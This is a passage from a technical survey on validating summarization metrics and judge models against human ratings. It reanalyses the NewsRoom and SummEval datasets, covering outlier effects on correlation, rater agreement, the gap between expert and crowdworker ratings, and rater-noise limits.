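| TextRank | 22.77 | 3.81 |
| Pointer-S | 24.50 | 3.73 |
| Pointer-N | 26.02 | 3.50 |
| Pointer-C | 20.25 | 3.46 |
| Fragments | 88.46 | 3.08 |
| Abs-N | 5.88 | 2.40 |

The raters ranked no system above the baseline that copies three sentences. Fragments' ROUGE-1 score is almost three times as high as any other system's, but the raters ranked it second from last.

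### ROUGE-1 with and without Fragments

The NewsRoom paper reports these two columns but not the correlation between them. Calculated by hand, the system-level Pearson correlation between ROUGE-1 and the human ratings is −0.004 for all seven systems. It rises to 0.96 when Fragments is excluded.

The numerator of Pearson's formula shows how one system can do this. Each system contributes the product of its two deviations from the mean. Fragments contributes −20.45, because its ROUGE-1 is far above average and its rating below average. Abs-N is far below average on both and contributes +26.26. The other five together contribute −6.13, since the huge score of Fragments has raised the mean ROUGE-1 above every one of them. Hence

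$$r = \frac{-20.45 + 26.26 - 6.13}{\sqrt{1.85 \times 4183}} \approx -0.004$$

Fragments alone accounts for 78 percent of the squared ROUGE-1 deviations in the denominator.

The ROUGE-1 scores are averages over NewsRoom's full released test set, while the ratings cover only the 60 articles. This difference probably matters little. Sun and Nenkova left out Fragments because its summaries were incomprehensible. With their new ratings of the other six systems, they obtained Pearson correlations of 0.93 for informativeness and 0.96 for relevance.

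Leaving out more systems changes the result again:

| Systems included | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Without Fragments | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Without Fragments and Abs-N | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Without Fragments, Abs-N and Lede-3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

In the last three rows, ROUGE-1 misorders the same three pairs. It ranks Pointer-N first, Pointer-S second and TextRank third among these three systems, while the raters ranked them in the reverse order. With four systems, those are three of the six pairs, so Kendall's tau is 0. Adding Lede-3 and Abs-N creates nine more pairs, all of which ROUGE-1 orders correctly. The correlation rises to 0.96 because the added systems are easy to rank, although ROUGE-1 still misorders the original three pairs.

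Adding Fragments lowers the rank coefficients less than Pearson's, because Fragments can be at most six places out of order, however large its score is. But rank coefficients are coarse with so few systems. With six systems and no ties, the highest possible Spearman coefficient below 1 is 0.943, which results from swapping two neighbors. Sun and Nenkova tested eight measures that compare a summary with the reference using word or sentence vectors. On informativeness, the eight had only four different Spearman correlations, from 0.714 to 1, while their Pearson correlations were all between 0.98 and 1. This is probably because Abs-N is so much worse than the other systems that any measure that places it far below them gets a high Pearson correlation.

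### When to leave an outlier out

Machine translation researchers have found the same problem with more systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalyzed the 2019 edition of the field's metrics competition. One metric, YiSi-2, compares a translation with the source sentence and needs no reference. For English to German, its system-level Pearson correlation with human judgment was 0.92 over 22 systems. Two of those systems were much worse than the others, and YiSi-2 had scored them low. Without them, the correlation fell to −0.01.

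An outlier can also hide a real relationship. For Gujarati to English, YiSi-2 gave a high score to one poor system, and its correlation was −0.57 over all 11 systems but 0.82 without that one. Outliers can make different metrics look alike, too. For English to German, BLEU, which measures word overlap, had a correlation of 0.97, and YiSi-1, which compares meanings with the reference, had 0.99. Without the two outliers, the correlations were 0.81 for BLEU and 0.92 for YiSi-1.

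Anyone who removes systems until the correlation looks right can get almost any answer, so Mathur and colleagues propose a fixed rule. For a system with human score $s_j$, it calculates

$$z_j = \frac{s_j - \mathrm{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \mathrm{median}\,|s - \mathrm{median}(s)|}$$

and drops the system if $z_j$ is above 2.5 or below −2.5. The rule uses medians because an outlier would distort the mean and standard deviation that are supposed to detect it. It also looks only at the human scores. If a metric gives an absurd score to a system of ordinary quality, that is an error by the metric, and removing the system would remove the evidence.

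This rule keeps Fragments. The median rating of the seven systems is 3.50 and the denominator is 0.46, so $z$ is −0.9 for Fragments and −2.4 for Abs-N, which is just inside the limit. The official correlation of ROUGE-1 on NewsRoom would be zero. If Fragments is excluded for some other reason, the remaining ratings are closer together, so the denominator shrinks to 0.26 and $z$ for Abs-N becomes −4.7. The rule then removes Abs-N, and the correlation falls from 0.96 to 0.72.

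There is a good reason to exclude Fragments that is unrelated to its scores. It needs the reference summary to work, so nobody choosing a summarizer could use it, and it doesn't belong in a test of whether ROUGE-1 can compare real summarizers. But it is the most useful of the seven systems for testing whether a high ROUGE-1 guarantees a readable summary, because it shows that it doesn't. That could matter to a developer who trains a system to maximize ROUGE. Sun and Nenkova explained why they left Fragments out. They also explained why they left two weak systems out of the DUC 2002 data, noting that ROUGE and the vector measures both exceeded 0.9 when these were included. Mathur and colleagues advise reporting the correlation both with and without outliers, and plotting the metric's scores against the human scores. Such a plot for NewsRoom has only seven points, so Fragments would be easy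 to spot.

Seven systems would be a small sample even without an outlier. In the German-to-English translation data from 2019, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth. Mathur and colleagues think such swings are mostly noise, since the systems in each group are close in quality and four points are too few for a stable coefficient.

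### Why BERTScore scores 0.15 or 0.63

Using many articles doesn't prevent these effects, because the same seven systems summarized every article. In *DocAsRef*, Bao, Tu and Luo (2022) tested ten reference-free metrics on all three datasets and found much higher correlations on NewsRoom than on the other two. They attribute this to NewsRoom's systems differing so clearly in quality that most metrics can tell them apart. SummEval and RealSumm have many systems that perform similarly.

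Lawrence and colleagues got a stranger result in 2025 when they ran BERTScore on NewsRoom with two different language models supplying the word vectors. With bert-base-uncased, BERTScore's correlation with the ratings averaged 0.15 over the four dimensions. With roberta-large, a larger model related to BERT, it averaged 0.63, as high as judge models based on GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged between 0.57 and 0.63. On SummEval the same change raised BERTScore only from 0.23 to 0.35, well below GPT-4 Turbo. Lawrence and colleagues left NewsRoom out of their main results because of this inconsistency. At least the low figure seems reliable, since Wu and colleagues also used a BERT model and obtained correlations between 0.11 and 0.17.

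Lawrence and colleagues are suspicious of the NewsRoom ratings. They found correlations of 0.55 to 0.79 between the four dimensions, whereas on SummEval most pairs were below 0.5 and only coherence and relevance reached 0.79. Some of the correlation on NewsRoom is to be expected, because Abs-N is poor in every respect and Lede-3 is good in every respect. Some may come from raters who form one opinion of a summary and repeat it for all four dimensions, which would fit TextRank's odd relevance ratings. In either case, a metric that captures overall quality will do well on all four dimensions, so its four correlations are closer to one result than to four separate ones.

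This can explain why a metric does equally well on every dimension, but not why two versions of BERTScore differ so much, because both faced the same ratings. Fragments may be part of the explanation. Suppose the raters order the seven summaries of an article as they order the systems on average, with Fragments sixth. A metric that ranks the other six perfectly but puts Fragments first misplaces it by five ranks and shifts five other summaries by one rank each. Its Spearman correlation on that article is

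$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(5^2 + 5 \times 1^2)}{7\,(7^2 - 1)} \approx 0.46$$

So a metric that always overrates Fragments could hardly average more than 0.46 at sample level, even if it ranks the other systems well. BERTScore with BERT is below that limit, and BERTScore with roberta-large is above it. Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that overrating Fragments lowers a metric's correlation. The precision version of BERTScore, which measures only whether the summary's words have counterparts in the reference, should be the most likely to overrate Fragments, and its correlations were slightly negative on all four dimensions. The recall version's were between 0.22 and 0.30. Rerunning both models without Fragments would show whether it explains the difference between them.

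The text that BERTScore compares the summary with could be another cause. Lawrence and colleagues don't specify whether they used the reference or the article, and the choice matters on NewsRoom. Its references average only 1.43 sentences, according to Wu and colleagues, so a good summary can easily contain important facts that the reference leaves out. When Bao and colleagues gave BERTScore the article instead of the reference, using roberta-large, its correlations on NewsRoom were between 0.66 and 0.80. Wu and colleagues tried both texts with a simpler measure, the cosine between two BERT vectors, each representing a whole text. Its correlations were at most 0.05 when they compared the summary with the reference, and at least 0.35 when they compared it with the article.

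## SummEval: four quality dimensions rated by experts and crowdworkers

For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues picked 100 articles at random from the CNN/DailyMail test set and collected summaries of them from 16 systems, more than twice as many as in NewsRoom. Nearly all the systems were neural models published between 2017 and 2019. A panel of three experts and a separate panel of five crowdworkers rated each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four quality dimensions. This produced 12,800 annotations, counting one rater's four marks for a summary as one annotation.

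Four of the systems are extractive, including Lead-3, the same baseline as NewsRoom's Lede-3. The others are abstractive and range from a pointer-generator, like those in NewsRoom, to T5, BART and Pegasus, which were pretrained on huge text collections before being trained to summarize. No system had access to the reference summary, so SummEval has no counterpart to Fragments.

### What the raters saw

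The rating screen showed the article, a group of summaries and a short definition of each dimension. In condensed form, the definitions were these:

| Dimension | Question for the raters |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the summary contain all the important points of the article, and only those? |
| Consistency | Do the facts in the summary match the article, with nothing made up? |
| Fluency | Are the individual sentences well written and grammatical? |
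| Coherence | Do the sentences fit together and read naturally as a whole? |

The four dimensions come from the 2019 study by Kryściński and colleagues, in which crowdworkers rated the outputs of 13 systems. The SummEval paper also gives longer definitions, under which repetition lowers relevance, and formatting or capitalization errors lower fluency. The capitalization rule is awkward because the summaries in SummEval have no capital letters. The experts evidently overlooked this, since they gave most summaries full marks for fluency.

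Researchers who test judge models on SummEval often give them different instructions from those the human raters received. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) compares the fluency instructions in three such papers. Only one used the original definition, and it labelled the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another gave no definition, and the third wrote its own. Researchers also usually show judge models one or two summaries at a time, whereas the human raters saw five together.

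Every group of five included the article's reference summary, which gave raters a common point of comparison across groups. Fabbri and colleagues shuffled the groups and the order within them separately for each rater. A summary can look better or worse depending on what appears beside it, and the shuffling keeps this effect from always favoring the same system.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) reproduce a complete record in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. The article is about Paul Merson, a football columnist, who mocked the player Andros Townsend for coming on with seven minutes left in a 0–0 draw. According to the summary, it was Merson who came on, and Townsend scored in the 89th minute. It ends with an invitation to click for Arsenal news. All three experts gave the summary 1 for consistency. They gave it 2, 1 and 1 for coherence; 2, 1 and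 2 for relevance; and 4, 2 and 3 for fluency.

### Better judgment or convergence?

The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97 percent approval rate, and they earned 12 dollars an hour on average. The three experts had all written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Both panels received the same instructions, but only the experts rated in two rounds.

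In the second round, the experts reviewed summaries on which two of their scores differed by more than two points. If the other two experts' scores were within a point of each other, only the expert with the outlying score rechecked it. Otherwise, all three rechecked their scores. For example, one expert rechecked when the scores were 5, 5 and 1, and all three did when they were 5, 3 and 1. The fluency scores of 4, 2 and 3 for the Merson summary differed by no more than two points, so they needed no review. While reviewing, the experts could see one another's first-round scores.

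Krippendorff's alpha among the experts rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. The crowdworkers, who had only one round, reached 0.49. So when both panels worked independently, the crowdworkers agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did.

The second round was almost certain to raise alpha, because it targeted only large disagreements and let an expert who disagreed with the other two see their scores. It probably also corrected some mistakes. An expert who gives a 1 when two colleagues give a 5 may have misread the article or clicked the wrong score, and Fabbri and colleagues asked the experts to remain critical and not simply adopt the majority's score. But the experts did not recheck scores that already agreed, so if all three had missed the same factual error, it went uncorrected.

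Alpha is also very sensitive to this kind of revision because it squares the differences between marks. For marks of 5, 5 and 1, the squared differences are 0, 16 and 16, which sum to 32. For marks of 5, 5 and 4, the sum is only 2. Changing the 1 to a 5 therefore removes as much disagreement as resolving 16 cases in which one expert was a point lower than the others.

A later dataset shows the same effect. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), three raters scored summaries of product opinions, then discussed every gap of two points or more until it had shrunk to one point or less. Average agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86, with increases on all seven dimensions. Because the rule required the gaps to shrink, this rise is almost no evidence of whether the scores became more accurate.

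A better test would be to have new experts rate the same summaries without seeing any scores, then check whether their ratings are closer to those from the first round or the second. Fabbri and colleagues did not do this. The nearest evidence is a re-rating by Hu and colleagues, which mostly confirmed the order of pairs rated a full point apart. Large differences in the released ratings therefore seem to be real, but we don't know whether the first-round ratings would have matched the new ratings less well.

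Agreement also differs widely between dimensions, which the overall alpha of 0.71 doesn't show. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) estimates the correlation between two single experts at 0.90 for consistency, 0.73 for fluency, 0.56 for coherence and 0.45 for relevance. Fabbri and colleagues think coherence and relevance are more subjective. The review rule may have added to the difference. Most summaries got a 5 for consistency, so a single low mark was likely to trigger a review, while differences of one or two points in relevance were left unchanged. Because the experts saw one another's scores, these correlations may also overstate how well independent experts would agree.

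### How the metrics did

The two panels' average ratings are almost uncorrelated, so Fabbri and colleagues used only the expert ratings to test metrics. Where a metric allowed it, they compared each summary with 11 references, the original and ten more from the study by Kryściński and colleagues. They then calculated Kendall's tau at system level. The table shows some of their results, with the highest value among all the metrics in bold for each dimension.

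| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | **0.71** | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore, recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore, precision | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore, F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| MoverScore | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| CHRF | **0.40** | 0.53 | 0.46 | **0.59** |
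| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | **0.61** | 0.43 |

ROUGE-3 counts shared sequences of three words. CHRF and METEOR come from machine translation. CHRF counts shared sequences of characters, while METEOR matches words, including synonyms and different forms of the same word.

ROUGE-1's tau of 0.25 for coherence means that it orders 62.5 percent of system pairs as the experts do, where guessing would get 50 percent right. The count was probably 85 of the 136 pairs among 17 systems, rather than 75 of the 120 pairs among 16. The published values for coherence, consistency and relevance are all multiples of 1/136, and the paper's table of average ratings has 17 rows because it lists two versions of Pegasus separately.

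CHRF has the highest correlation for coherence, 0.40, which means it ranks 95 of the 136 pairs of systems in the same order as the human ratings, only ten more than ROUGE-1. For the other dimensions, the highest correlations mean that 79 to 85 percent of pairs match the human order. Each of these results is the best of 24 metrics and variants tested on the same few systems, so part of the lead may be luck.

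BERTScore's correlation with human ratings of consistency depends almost entirely on the version used. The correlation is 0.66 for recall, negative for precision, and close to zero for F1. Extractive systems probably cause much of this difference. They get almost perfect marks for consistency because they copy from the article, but the sentences they copy contain details that the references leave out, which lowers their precision.

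ROUGE-L, often the main score reported for new summarizers, did worse than ROUGE-1 on every dimension. The choice of systems may have put it at a disadvantage. When developers had supplied several versions of a system, Fabbri and colleagues used the one with the highest ROUGE-L score, which may have narrowed the range of scores. Some developers had also trained their systems to score well on ROUGE-L. Fast-abs-rl, which was trained with ROUGE-L as a reward, has a ROUGE-L score of 0.381, compared with 0.361 for Lead-3. But the experts rated its coherence at 2.38, compared with 4.16 for Lead-3.

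### Ratings near the ceiling

The next table lists the average expert ratings in order of consistency. It also includes the original reference summaries.

| System | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanditSum | 3.28 | 4.99 | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Lead-3 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| NEUSUM | 3.22 | 4.98 | 4.90 | 3.82 |
| RNES | 3.71 | 4.97 | 4.81 | 4.06 |
| Unified-ext-abs | 3.60 | 4.96 | 4.85 | 3.85 |
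| Closed book decoder | 3.35 | 4.95 | 4.80 | 3.67 |
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
| T5 | 4.00 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.23 |
| Pegasus (C4) | 4.16 | 4.91 | 4.88 | 4.26 |
| Multi-task | 3.20 | 4.90 | 4.74 | 3.63 |
| Pegasus (dynamic mix) | 4.09 | 4.85 | 4.79 | 4.27 |
| ROUGESal | 3.44 | 4.82 | 4.86 | 3.83 |
| Fast-abs-rl | 2.38 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 3.52 |
| Pointer Generator | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
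| *Reference summaries* | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| Bottom-Up | 2.73 | 4.25 | 4.42 | 3.38 |
| GPT-2 (zero shot) | 3.63 | 3.40 | 3.97 | 3.30 |
| Improve-abs | 2.28 | 3.27 | 3.65 | 3.15 |

Twelve of the 17 systems have consistency ratings between 4.82 and 4.99, and 13 have fluency ratings between 4.74 and 4.94. Coherence and relevance ratings are much more spread out.

The 12 systems rated highest for consistency form 66 of the 136 pairs, so nearly half of tau depends on differences of at most 0.17 points. Many of these differences are too small to mean anything. Each average comes from 300 marks, three for each of 100 articles. If one expert had given one BanditSum summary a 1 instead of a 5, BanditSum's average would have fallen by 0.013, enough to drop it from first place to about level with the next two systems. Kendall's tau gives the order of any two of those three systems the same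 weight as the order of Lead-3 and Improve-abs, which are 1.71 points apart.

Pearson's coefficient has the opposite problem. GPT-2 and Improve-abs account for 78 percent of the squared deviations in consistency and 75 percent of those in fluency. A metric that scored these two systems 0 and all the others 1 could not distinguish BART from Bottom-Up, yet its Pearson correlation with the consistency ratings would be 0.94.

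This crude metric does fairly well on Kendall's tau too. It orders 30 pairs correctly, namely each of the two weak systems against each of the other 15, and ties the remaining 106. Tau-b is therefore

$$\tau_b = \frac{30}{\sqrt{30 \times 136}} \approx 0.47$$

That is not far below ROUGE-1's 0.53, though the metric's tau would average only 0.22 if it broke its ties at random. A metric can therefore correlate moderately with consistency by doing little more than scoring two bad systems below the rest.

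Ratings for single summaries cluster even more tightly. Haldar and colleagues found that the median expert rating for fluency was 5 for 86 percent of summaries. On a typical article, that is about 14 of the 16 summaries, and ties among those 14 account for 91 of the article's 120 pairs. A sample-level correlation computed from these medians would depend mainly on where the metric puts the other two summaries. Averaging the three expert marks produces fewer ties, because a single 4 separates a summary from those with three 5s.

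Because of the ceiling, agreement and correlation can also diverge. A judge model that gave every summary a 5 for fluency would match the expert median 86 percent of the time, but its correlation would be undefined. Haldar and colleagues' two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, matched the median on only 13 and 25 percent of summaries, usually because they gave lower marks. But their tau-b values were positive, at 0.25 and 0.30. The low marks may have come partly from the instructions, which told the judges to penalize capitalization errors even though the texts had no capitals.

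*ReFeR* (2024), which presents a method for combining several judge models, goes further and rejects SummEval as a benchmark for that method. It counts more than 1,300 summaries rated 5 for consistency and more than 1,100 rated 5 for fluency. In its experiments, the small model Gemma-2-9B had an average Kendall correlation of 0.415, higher than the 0.382 of the full method, which used GPT-4o-mini for the final score. The paper's explanation is that small models give high marks to nearly everything and so happen to resemble the experts. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-9B also did better on coherence, where the expert ratings are well spread. Uniformly high marks also wouldn't produce a correlation, so the model must have given lower marks to some of the summaries that the experts marked down.

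### References that score below the systems

The human-written references did poorly. Twelve systems have higher average ratings than the references for coherence, 14 for consistency, 10 for fluency and 10 for relevance. Lead-3 also has higher ratings than the references on all four dimensions.

Fabbri and colleagues found that low-rated references often contained leftover links and teasers for other stories. One reference about the footballer Radamel Falcao ends by inviting the reader to click for Manchester United news. The experts gave it 5.0 for fluency but only 2.0 for consistency and 2.3 for relevance, because they treated anything not in the article as invented. Many references are also bullet points joined into a paragraph, which makes them less coherent.

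Leftover links alone cannot explain the low consistency rating. Kryściński and colleagues flagged 4 percent of the references. Even if each of those had lost four points, the average would have dropped by only about 0.17, but it is 0.53 below the maximum. Their automatic search must have missed some flaws, or the references often include facts that are not in the article, such as a date.

A reference-based metric therefore often compares a summary with a reference that is worse than the summary itself. A summary identical to the Falcao reference would get a perfect ROUGE score. Leaving out the advertisement would lower the score, although readers would prefer the result.

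Adding ten references reduces the influence of any single bad one, but SummEval has no expert ratings for the additional texts, so their quality is uncertain. In a 2019 study, Kryściński and colleagues found that more references did not help. Using crowdworkers' ratings of relevance, they measured a Pearson correlation with ROUGE-1 of 0.07 with one reference, 0.03 with five and 0.05 with ten. All three values are too close to zero to show much about the value of extra references.

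Metrics that use no reference do no better on coherence, so poor references are also not the main reason metrics do badly on it. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in words missing from the article. SUPERT compares the summary with important sentences taken from the article. BLANC has a correlation of 0.07 with coherence and 0.26 with relevance, and SUPERT has 0.10 and 0.24, all lower than the correlations for ROUGE-1. Most of the metrics Fabbri and colleagues tested measure matches in words or meaning, and such matches reveal little about whether one sentence follows from another.

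### Where to get the data

Researchers who want the SummEval ratings may now have to use a copy hosted elsewhere. Narayanan reports that the official download address required a login and returned an access error as of August 30, 2026. The official file never contained the articles, so users have to download the CNN and Daily Mail stories separately and run a script that matches them to the summaries (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020, *Summarization Repository*).

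Narayanan used a copy of SummEval from the PairS code repository. It contains 1,600 summaries with ratings from all eight raters, the text of the articles, and 11 references per article. To check the copy, Narayanan recalculated the agreement among the crowdworkers and got an average of 0.496 over the four dimensions, close to the published 0.492. Agreement among the experts on coherence and relevance also matched another group's published figures. The copy's "id" field identifies the article, not the summary, so a program that uses it as a unique key will reduce the 1,600 summaries to 100 without warning.

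Other copies differ in content. KnutJaegersberg/summeval_pairs keeps the individual marks but has 1,700 summaries from 17 systems, probably because Fabbri and colleagues updated the annotation file to include all the models from the paper. Both counts appear in published work. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), for example, uses 1,700 summaries. Papers that use different versions test metrics on slightly different sets of systems, even if they all call the data SummEval.

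The copy named mteb/summeval has only one average score for each summary, so nobody can use it to study disagreement between raters or compare the two panels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) draws on this copy but describes a dataset of 700 summaries from seven systems. MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into vectors, also uses it. A bug in the first version of MTEB's SummEval task produced incorrect main scores. Version 2 fixed it, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

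## The same summaries rated by experts and by crowdworkers

In SummEval, experts and crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries under the same instructions, which allows a rare check on whether "human judgment" depends on who is judging. If both panels measured the same qualities, they would mostly like the same summaries. Fabbri and colleagues averaged each panel's ratings for every summary and found a Pearson correlation close to 0 between the two sets of averages.

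Their examples are summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. The experts gave a clear, accurate summary 5.0 on all four dimensions, while the crowdworkers gave it between 3.4 and 3.8. In another summary, the incident was "caught on a manhole cover", and the average consistency score was 2.0 from the experts and 3.4 from the crowdworkers. A third contains the words "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency but 5.0 for consistency, and the crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Fabbri and colleagues think the crowdworkers mistook the repetition for a factual problem. But fluency was the lowest of the crowdworkers' four marks for that summary, so they may have recognized the repetition as a fluency problem and kept all their marks near the middle.

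The crowd ratings are also little help in picking out bad summaries. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, counted a summary as poor if the experts rated it 3 or lower. For coherence, the experts rated 46 percent of the summaries flagged by the crowd panel as poor, compared with 41 percent of all summaries, so choosing at random would have worked almost as well. The corresponding figures were 24 and 21 percent for relevance, 9 and 7 for fluency, and 8 and 10 for consistency. When GPT-4 rated a summary poor for coherence, the experts agreed 79 percent of the time.

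Most researchers ignore the crowd panel. *HaRiM+* (2022) plots the two panels' average ratings against each other and finds no visible relation. It uses the expert ratings because the experts agreed more in their second round. That is a weak reason, because the rules of that round made higher agreement almost certain.

### One judge, two panels

Narayanan measured how the gap between the panels affects the apparent quality of a judge model. The judges were six open language models from the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each judge received the article, the summary and a definition of the dimension. Narayanan calculated the judge's score as the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, instead of having it write an answer. A judge that put 70 percent on 4 and 30 percent on 5 would score the summary 4.3.

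The table gives dataset-level Pearson correlations. The judge is the 32B version.

| Correlation between | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert average | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| Judge and crowd average | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Expert average and crowd average | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One expert and the other two | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.794 | 0.595 |
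| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

On average, the same scores correlate 0.55 with one group of raters and 0.04 with the other. The gap is far too large to be sampling error. Even the smallest gap, for fluency, is 0.405 (95 percent interval: 0.337 to 0.471).

Two results are evidence against blaming the low correlations with the crowd on weak judges. First, larger judges did no better with the crowd, even though the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest judge to 0.55 for the largest. None of the 24 correlations with the crowd (six judges, four dimensions) exceeded 0.073. The rise with the experts was uneven, with the 3B judge below the 1.5B one, which Narayanan attributes to sensitivity to the prompt. Second, the experts' ratings predict the crowd's no better than the 32B judge's do.

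The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since each one's ratings correlate at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Careless crowdworkers usually agree less. *LongEval* (2023) planted errors in summaries and asked Mechanical Turk workers to detect them. The workers were right only 62 percent of the time on a two-way choice, and their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. A closer parallel to SummEval is *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), in which carefully screened Mechanical Turk workers agreed strongly with one another but matched expert judgments less well than expected.

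### What the crowd ratings vary with

To find out what the crowdworkers were responding to, Narayanan used eta-squared, the share of the variation in a set of scores that lies between groups. With $\bar h_g$ for the average of group $g$, $n_g$ for its size and $\bar h$ for the overall average,

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar h_g - \bar h)^2}{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}$$

Grouping the 1,600 summaries by system shows how far the ratings separate the 16 systems, and grouping them by article shows how far they separate the 100 articles. Even random scores give a value above 0, because group averages differ by chance. The expected value for random scores is the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of summaries minus one, which is 15/1599, or 0.009, for systems and 99/1599, or 0.062, for articles.

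| Ratings | Eta-squared by system | Eta-squared by article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.179 to 0.339 | 0.054 to 0.232 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006 to 0.012 | 0.109 to 0.155 |
| 32B judge | 0.323 to 0.449 | 0.128 to 0.178 |
| Random scores | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The experts see large differences between the 16 summarizers, but the crowd ratings don't separate them at all. A ranking based on the crowd ratings would be noise. The ratings do vary by article more than chance would allow, and Narayanan concludes that crowdworkers respond to properties that all 16 summaries of an article share.

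Narayanan estimates that about 83 percent of the variance in the crowd's average ratings reflects agreement among the workers. Articles account for at most 16 percent and systems for about 1 percent, so most of the agreement must be about individual summaries. The five workers consistently prefer some summaries of an article to others, but their preferences are almost unrelated to which system wrote the summary or to the opinions of the experts and the judge.

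It isn't obvious what such a preference could be. The crowdworkers' overall average has a correlation of 0.068 with the experts' overall average. It should be higher if, as Fabbri and colleagues suggested, the crowdworkers formed one overall impression and let it influence all four marks. The crowd ratings don't follow length either, with correlations between −0.006 and 0.087. Taking the most probable digit as the judge's score, instead of the weighted average, gave the same pattern.

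The two panels also worked under different conditions, since only the experts had a second round. *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization* (Iskender, 2020) criticizes earlier crowd studies, including SummEval, for gaps such as missing qualification tests and missing information about the number of workers. Narayanan doesn't claim to know the cause, or that the experts are right. The study is also limited by its use of a single model family and a single prompt template for the judge, and by judging criteria worded differently from the raters' instructions.

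Few other datasets allow a comparison of expert and crowdworker ratings. Narayanan checked 13 datasets used to validate judge models, and only SummEval has two identifiable panels rating the same individual outputs of several systems. The nearest precedent is in machine translation, where Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently.

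### Do the crowd ratings belong to other summaries?

A clerical error would also explain the figures. Suppose a processing step shuffled each article's 16 sets of five crowd marks among its 16 summaries. The crowdworkers would still appear to agree, because the marks in each set would stay together. Each article's average would stay the same, preserving the variation by article, but the variation by system would disappear because each system would get a mixture of marks meant for all 16. Correlations with anything particular to a summary, such as its length or expert rating, would drop to nearly 0. Narayanan's results show all of these features.

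The results also rule out some versions of the error. If the system names had been swapped in the same way for every article, the ratings would still separate 16 groups. If ratings had moved freely between articles, the variation by article would be gone. SummEval's interface shuffled the summaries separately for each rater, which is an obvious possible source of error, but losing those separate orders would have mixed up the five ratings for each summary and removed most of the agreement between raters.

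No direct evidence supports this hypothesis, and nobody appears to have reported such an error. Fabbri and colleagues mention none in the README published with the data or in their later update log. The error would also have to predate the release, because they found the near-zero correlation in their own data. Narayanan's check of the copied data could not have caught it, because Krippendorff's alpha stays the same if a whole set of marks moves to another summary.

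In tests by Lawrence and colleagues, NewsRoom's crowd ratings correlated well with judge models' scores, which is one reason to take the idea seriously. Agreement is easier on NewsRoom because its systems are uneven in quality, but the result shows that crowdworkers and judge models can respond to the same things.

A new crowd panel could test the hypothesis by rating only 160 summaries, 16 for each of ten articles. If the panel reproduced the old averages for each article but not the old order within articles, the old ratings would very probably be attached to the wrong summaries. If it reproduced the old order, crowdworkers would be seeing something in these summaries that the experts don't. Until someone runs this test, SummEval is poor evidence about the abilities of crowdworkers in general, and therefore weak support for Li and colleagues' conclusion that crowdsourcing is not worth the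 effort.

### How rater noise limits correlation

Even when the marks are in the right places, a panel of three gives a noisy average, and that noise limits how well any metric can do. The standard model writes a summary's average rating as $h = t + e$. Here $t$ is the average that an unlimited number of raters of the same kind would give, and $e$ is the error that comes from asking only a few. Reliability is the share of the variance that belongs to $t$:

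$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}$$

The correlation between two single raters estimates the reliability of one rater, $R_1$. Averaging $k$ raters leaves the variance of $t$ unchanged and divides the variance of the error by $k$, provided that the raters' errors are independent. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

For relevance, the ratings of two SummEval experts correlate at 0.453, so the reliability of the three-expert average is $3 \times 0.453 / (1 + 2 \times 0.453) \approx 0.713$.

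Now imagine a perfect metric that outputs $t$ itself. Because the error is unrelated to $t$, the covariance of $t$ and $h$ is just the variance of $t$, and the metric's correlation with the ratings is

$$r(t, h) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(t)\,\mathrm{Var}(h)}} = \sqrt{R}$$

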